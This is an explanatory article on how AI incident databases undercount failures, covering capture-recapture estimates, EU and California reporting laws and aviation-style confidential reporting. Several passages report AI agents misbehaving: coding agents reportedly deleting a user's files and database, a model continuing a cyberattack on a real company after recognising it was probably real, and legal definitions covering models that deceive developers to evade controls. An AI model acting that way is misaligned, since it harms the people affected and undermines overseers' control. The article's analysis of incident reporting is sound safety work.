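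The 29 incidents with injuries or deaths are 40% of the 72, but the share among all AI failures could be much lower if newspapers cover failures that hurt someone more often than other failures. Suppose AI systems fail 10,000 times in a year and 100 of those failures cause an injury. If newspapers cover 50 of those 100 and 75 of the other 9,900, then 40% of the failures they cover involve an injury, compared with 1% of all failures.

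The entries can support a list of ways systems fail, because a single confirmed case proves that a failure is possible. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly failed to detect the glass of a Chicago bus shelter and crashed into it. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, hit a bus shelter in the same city. Any maker of delivery robots can now add glass walls to its tests. But the two entries can't show how often such robots hit glass, because, unlike Waymo's crash record, they don't include mileage, and other collisions may have gone unreported.

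### How companies respond

News stories rarely explain a failure in technical detail, so since 2023 the editors have also tagged responses in which the developer or operator acknowledges what happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied these responses across 962 incidents and 4,743 reports.

The paper found 163 reports tagged as responses, covering 48 incidents. (It gives the total as 64 in one place, but 163 fits its statement that 97% of the tagged reports didn't qualify.) Only five of the reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. The others mostly recorded quotes that companies gave to journalists, or reactions from victims, parents and legislators. Even in the five official statements, companies said little about what they had learned or would change.

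Having an obvious company to blame didn't make a response more likely.

| Who built and operated the system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody known for either role | 9% | 29% |

Most incidents in the second row involved deepfakes. In the best-known case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Parents organised, the police investigated, and legislators called for new laws, so the incident drew 21 responses even though nobody had identified who made the software.

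Richards and colleagues conclude that public pressure can build even when nobody can be held responsible. The difference in recorded responses is too large to be due to chance, but part of it may come from timing. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, just as deepfakes were becoming common, and may have tagged older incidents at large technology companies less thoroughly. The paper also offers tentative evidence that companies respond more seriously to organisations than to individual users. For example, Microsoft opened an official probe within a month when it harmed an organisation, but published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages.

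### Four ways to quadruple a count

The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, which cites Stanford University's AI Index. Headlines often treat this rise as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. But the yearly count is a product of three quantities:

entries = uses × harmful failures per use × share of failures recorded

With invented numbers, very different changes can each turn 90 entries into 360.

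| | Uses (millions) | Harmful failures per million uses | Share recorded | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 | 90 | 1% | 90 |
| More use | 400 | 90 | 1% | 360 |
| More press attention | 100 | 90 | 4% | 360 |
| Worse systems | 100 | 360 | 1% | 360 |
| Safer systems, much more use | 1,000 | 18 | 2% | 360 |

In the last row, each use is five times safer than in the starting year, yet the database grows as fast as it does when systems get worse. The number of people harmed still doubles, from 9,000 to 18,000, which matters to a government even if it doesn't show declining reliability.

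The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor offers a partial check. It uses software to find incidents and hazards in news articles and lists more than 17,000 of them. The OECD says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. This suggests that some of the rise comes from more reporting on AI in general. The decline doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because the proportion would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' share prices.

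The share of incidents recorded also depends on a handful of people. Four named submitters had supplied about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. Fewer incidents may be recorded while one of them is away.

One editor's searches can change how many incidents a database records from a country. Reports of fake election videos in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through older cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in the summer batch come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

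The yearly figures keep changing too. Editors date an incident by when it happened, if they can, so some entries added in summer 2026 count toward 2020 or 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the numbers for past years are still being revised. The count for the latest year is therefore usually incomplete and may understate growth over the year before.

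### Failures that never become news

Those 15 incidents were missing from the database until the search in Kosovo. Richards and colleagues say its reports come almost exclusively from English-language media. In AIAAIC, a similar collection of AI incidents and controversies, 47% of the entries that Agarwal and Nene examined concerned the United States. Some of this imbalance reflects where companies first release their products. But a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Bengali is much less likely to appear in either collection than one that gives the same advice in English.

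The databases also have a gap in their coverage of business software. Two entries from 2026 describe OpenAI coding agents that reportedly deleted a startup founder's files and a software engineer's database. A bank that lost data the same way would have good reason not to report it, and its customers might notice only an afternoon of slow service.

Many victims don't know that AI was involved. One entry concerns a lawsuit alleging that hiring tools from the company Eightfold secretly scored job applicants. An applicant whom such a tool wrongly rejects gets the same email as one rejected by a person, and so has no reason to contact a journalist. People may not even notice an error of a few pounds in their benefit payments. These unreported errors could outnumber all the incidents in the database, and they are the kind that reliability engineers would most like to count.

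Companies' own logs contain failures that outsiders never see. In September 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report about security incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies. Most weren't known to have caused real-world harm. The AI Incident Database put only 11 entries in its group for agents and cybersecurity from May to July. The two counts use different definitions, so their ratio doesn't measure under-reporting, but they show how much the total depends on who is counting. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks agents completed in the same period, which may have been in the billions.

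### Estimating what two databases both missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, also works on lists of incidents. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second sample. If 30% of the second sample have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake.

Suppose database A lists 300 incidents from one year, database B lists 200, and 60 appear in both. A therefore has 60 / 200, or 30%, of the incidents that B found. If it has 30% of all incidents, the total is

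N = (300 × 200) / 60 = 1,000

The two databases together list 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents, so about 560 of the estimated 1,000 are in neither. Because the overlap is only 60, chance could shift the estimate considerably, and an approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 810 to 1,170.

The calculation assumes that an incident's presence in A doesn't make it more likely to be in B. This assumption fails when both databases rely on the press. Suppose there were 5,000 incidents, of which 1,000 reached the news. If A's editors pick up 30% of the news stories and B's independently pick up 20%, the lists look the same as they did above. The estimate is still 1,000, which is the number of incidents in the news. The other 4,000 had no chance of appearing in either list, so the method can't detect them.

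The estimate falls further if both sets of editors notice the biggest stories. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 incidents get wide coverage. A lists 150 of these and 150 of the 800 obscure ones, while B lists 120 and 80. The expected overlap is then

(200 × 0.75 × 0.6) + (800 × 0.1875 × 0.1) = 90 + 15 = 105

| Situation | In A | In B | In both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident can reach both lists | 300 | 200 | 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
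| Only 1,000 incidents reach the news | 300 | 200 | 60 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Editors also favour big stories | 300 | 200 | 105 | 571 | 5,000 |

Copying between databases has the same effect. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's entries. In the first row of the table, adding 25 more of A's incidents to B would lower the estimate from 1,000 to 794.

Some mistakes raise the estimate instead. If one database records a deepfake campaign as one incident and the other records it as ten, an analyst may fail to match them. Missing 15 of the 60 matches in the first row would raise the estimate to 1,333. But this error would offset the missing incidents that no journalist heard about only by luck. A list from another kind of source, such as insurance claims or hospital records, would help more than a third collection of news stories.

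### Fields for a standard report

Combining databases is also difficult because they record different things. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database shared only six fields: an identifier, a title, a description, the date, the developer and the organisation using the system. AIAAIC also recorded the country, sector and technology. The AI Incident Database also recorded who was harmed, and has since added a field for the systems involved.

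Agarwal and Nene recommend standard fields, common categories for incidents and harms, regular audits of the entries, and laws that require or encourage reporting. The OECD has published a reporting framework that countries can share and adapt to their own laws. As of July 2025, however, there was no consensus on what an AI incident is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), whose own working definition includes near misses.

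Standard fields would make incidents easier to compare, but most of the fields above describe the failure rather than the system's use before it. Pan and colleagues want registries to publish exposure data too, including the number of systems deployed, and to link each failure to any later repair.

A report might say that a pharmacy's chatbot gave three customers the wrong dose in March, that all three used version 4.2, and that this version answered 600,000 questions about doses that month. An analyst could then calculate a rate of one known error per 200,000 questions and compare it with the next version's rate. This rate would be a minimum, because some customers won't have noticed the mistake. Without the number of questions, the report would show only that the chatbot can get doses wrong. Journalists can rarely find out that number, so somebody has to persuade or compel the company to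 provide it.

### Legal duties in December 2026

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, proposes combining voluntary and mandatory reports from organisations with citizen reporting, meaning reports by journalists, watchdogs and the public. The main mandatory schemes for AI in general are in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful models and took effect on 1 January 2026.

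| | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| To whom | National regulators | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
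| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What the public sees | No register of reports | No register of reports | An anonymised yearly summary |
| Exposure required | No | No | No |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category could cover a hiring tool that discriminates, the kind of unpublicized failure that news-based databases miss, but the provider can report it only after finding out about it.

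The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems was due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for these systems, in most cases to December 2027. Even on the original timetable, the record would cover only four months. The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines for its signatories, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for most other serious harm.

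SB 53 covers much less. It requires a report if a catastrophic risk materialises, which means a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It also requires one if the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model results in death or injury. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

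Many of the worst incidents of 2026 probably fall outside that definition. During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company whose web address matched a fictional target's, and kept attacking after recognising that the target was probably real. It reached several hundred rows of the company's data. As far as the public record shows, nobody was injured and the model didn't deceive its developer. The European code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline for reporting them.

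A report under SB 53 needs to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027. If that summary listed four incidents, readers would know that at least four had happened, but not how many models were in use or for how many hours.

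The secrecy is useful because a detailed public account of a security failure could help the next attacker, and companies may be franker in private. But a regulator could publish exposure figures, such as the total hours that all covered models spent working as agents, with little of that risk, because such totals reveal nothing about a particular incident. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems already have to monitor how their products perform in use, so many will have suitable figures.

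### Reporting without blame

Legal duties apply to incidents that a company already knows about and recognises as serious. Aviation has another channel for mistakes that only the person who made them may know about. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

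NASA collects the reports on behalf of the FAA. Unlike the FAA, NASA has no power to punish anyone, which gives people a reason to explain what went wrong. Suppose a pilot climbs to the wrong altitude and no other aircraft is nearby. Radar may record the altitude, but only the pilot can explain that they followed an instruction meant for a flight with a similar call sign. If ten other pilots describe the same confusion, airlines can change the call signs before two aircraft collide.

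Engineers at AI companies have similar knowledge. One may know that an agent deleted the wrong folder because a colleague had given the agent broader permissions than it needed. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they disclose serious dangers, but neither it nor the AI Act offers people who report their own mistakes a waiver like the FAA's. The thousands of agent incidents with no known harm would suit such a scheme well.

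NASA warns that even these reports can't show how common a problem is. The count gives only a minimum because reporting is voluntary, and pilots have the most to gain from it when they suspect that the FAA has already noticed their error. Reports of altitude errors could double after air traffic control installed a better automatic detector, even if the number of errors stayed the same.

Aviation's failure rates come from accident records and traffic figures. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Deaths in airline crashes are hard to hide, specialists investigate them, and airlines know how many passengers they carried and how far.
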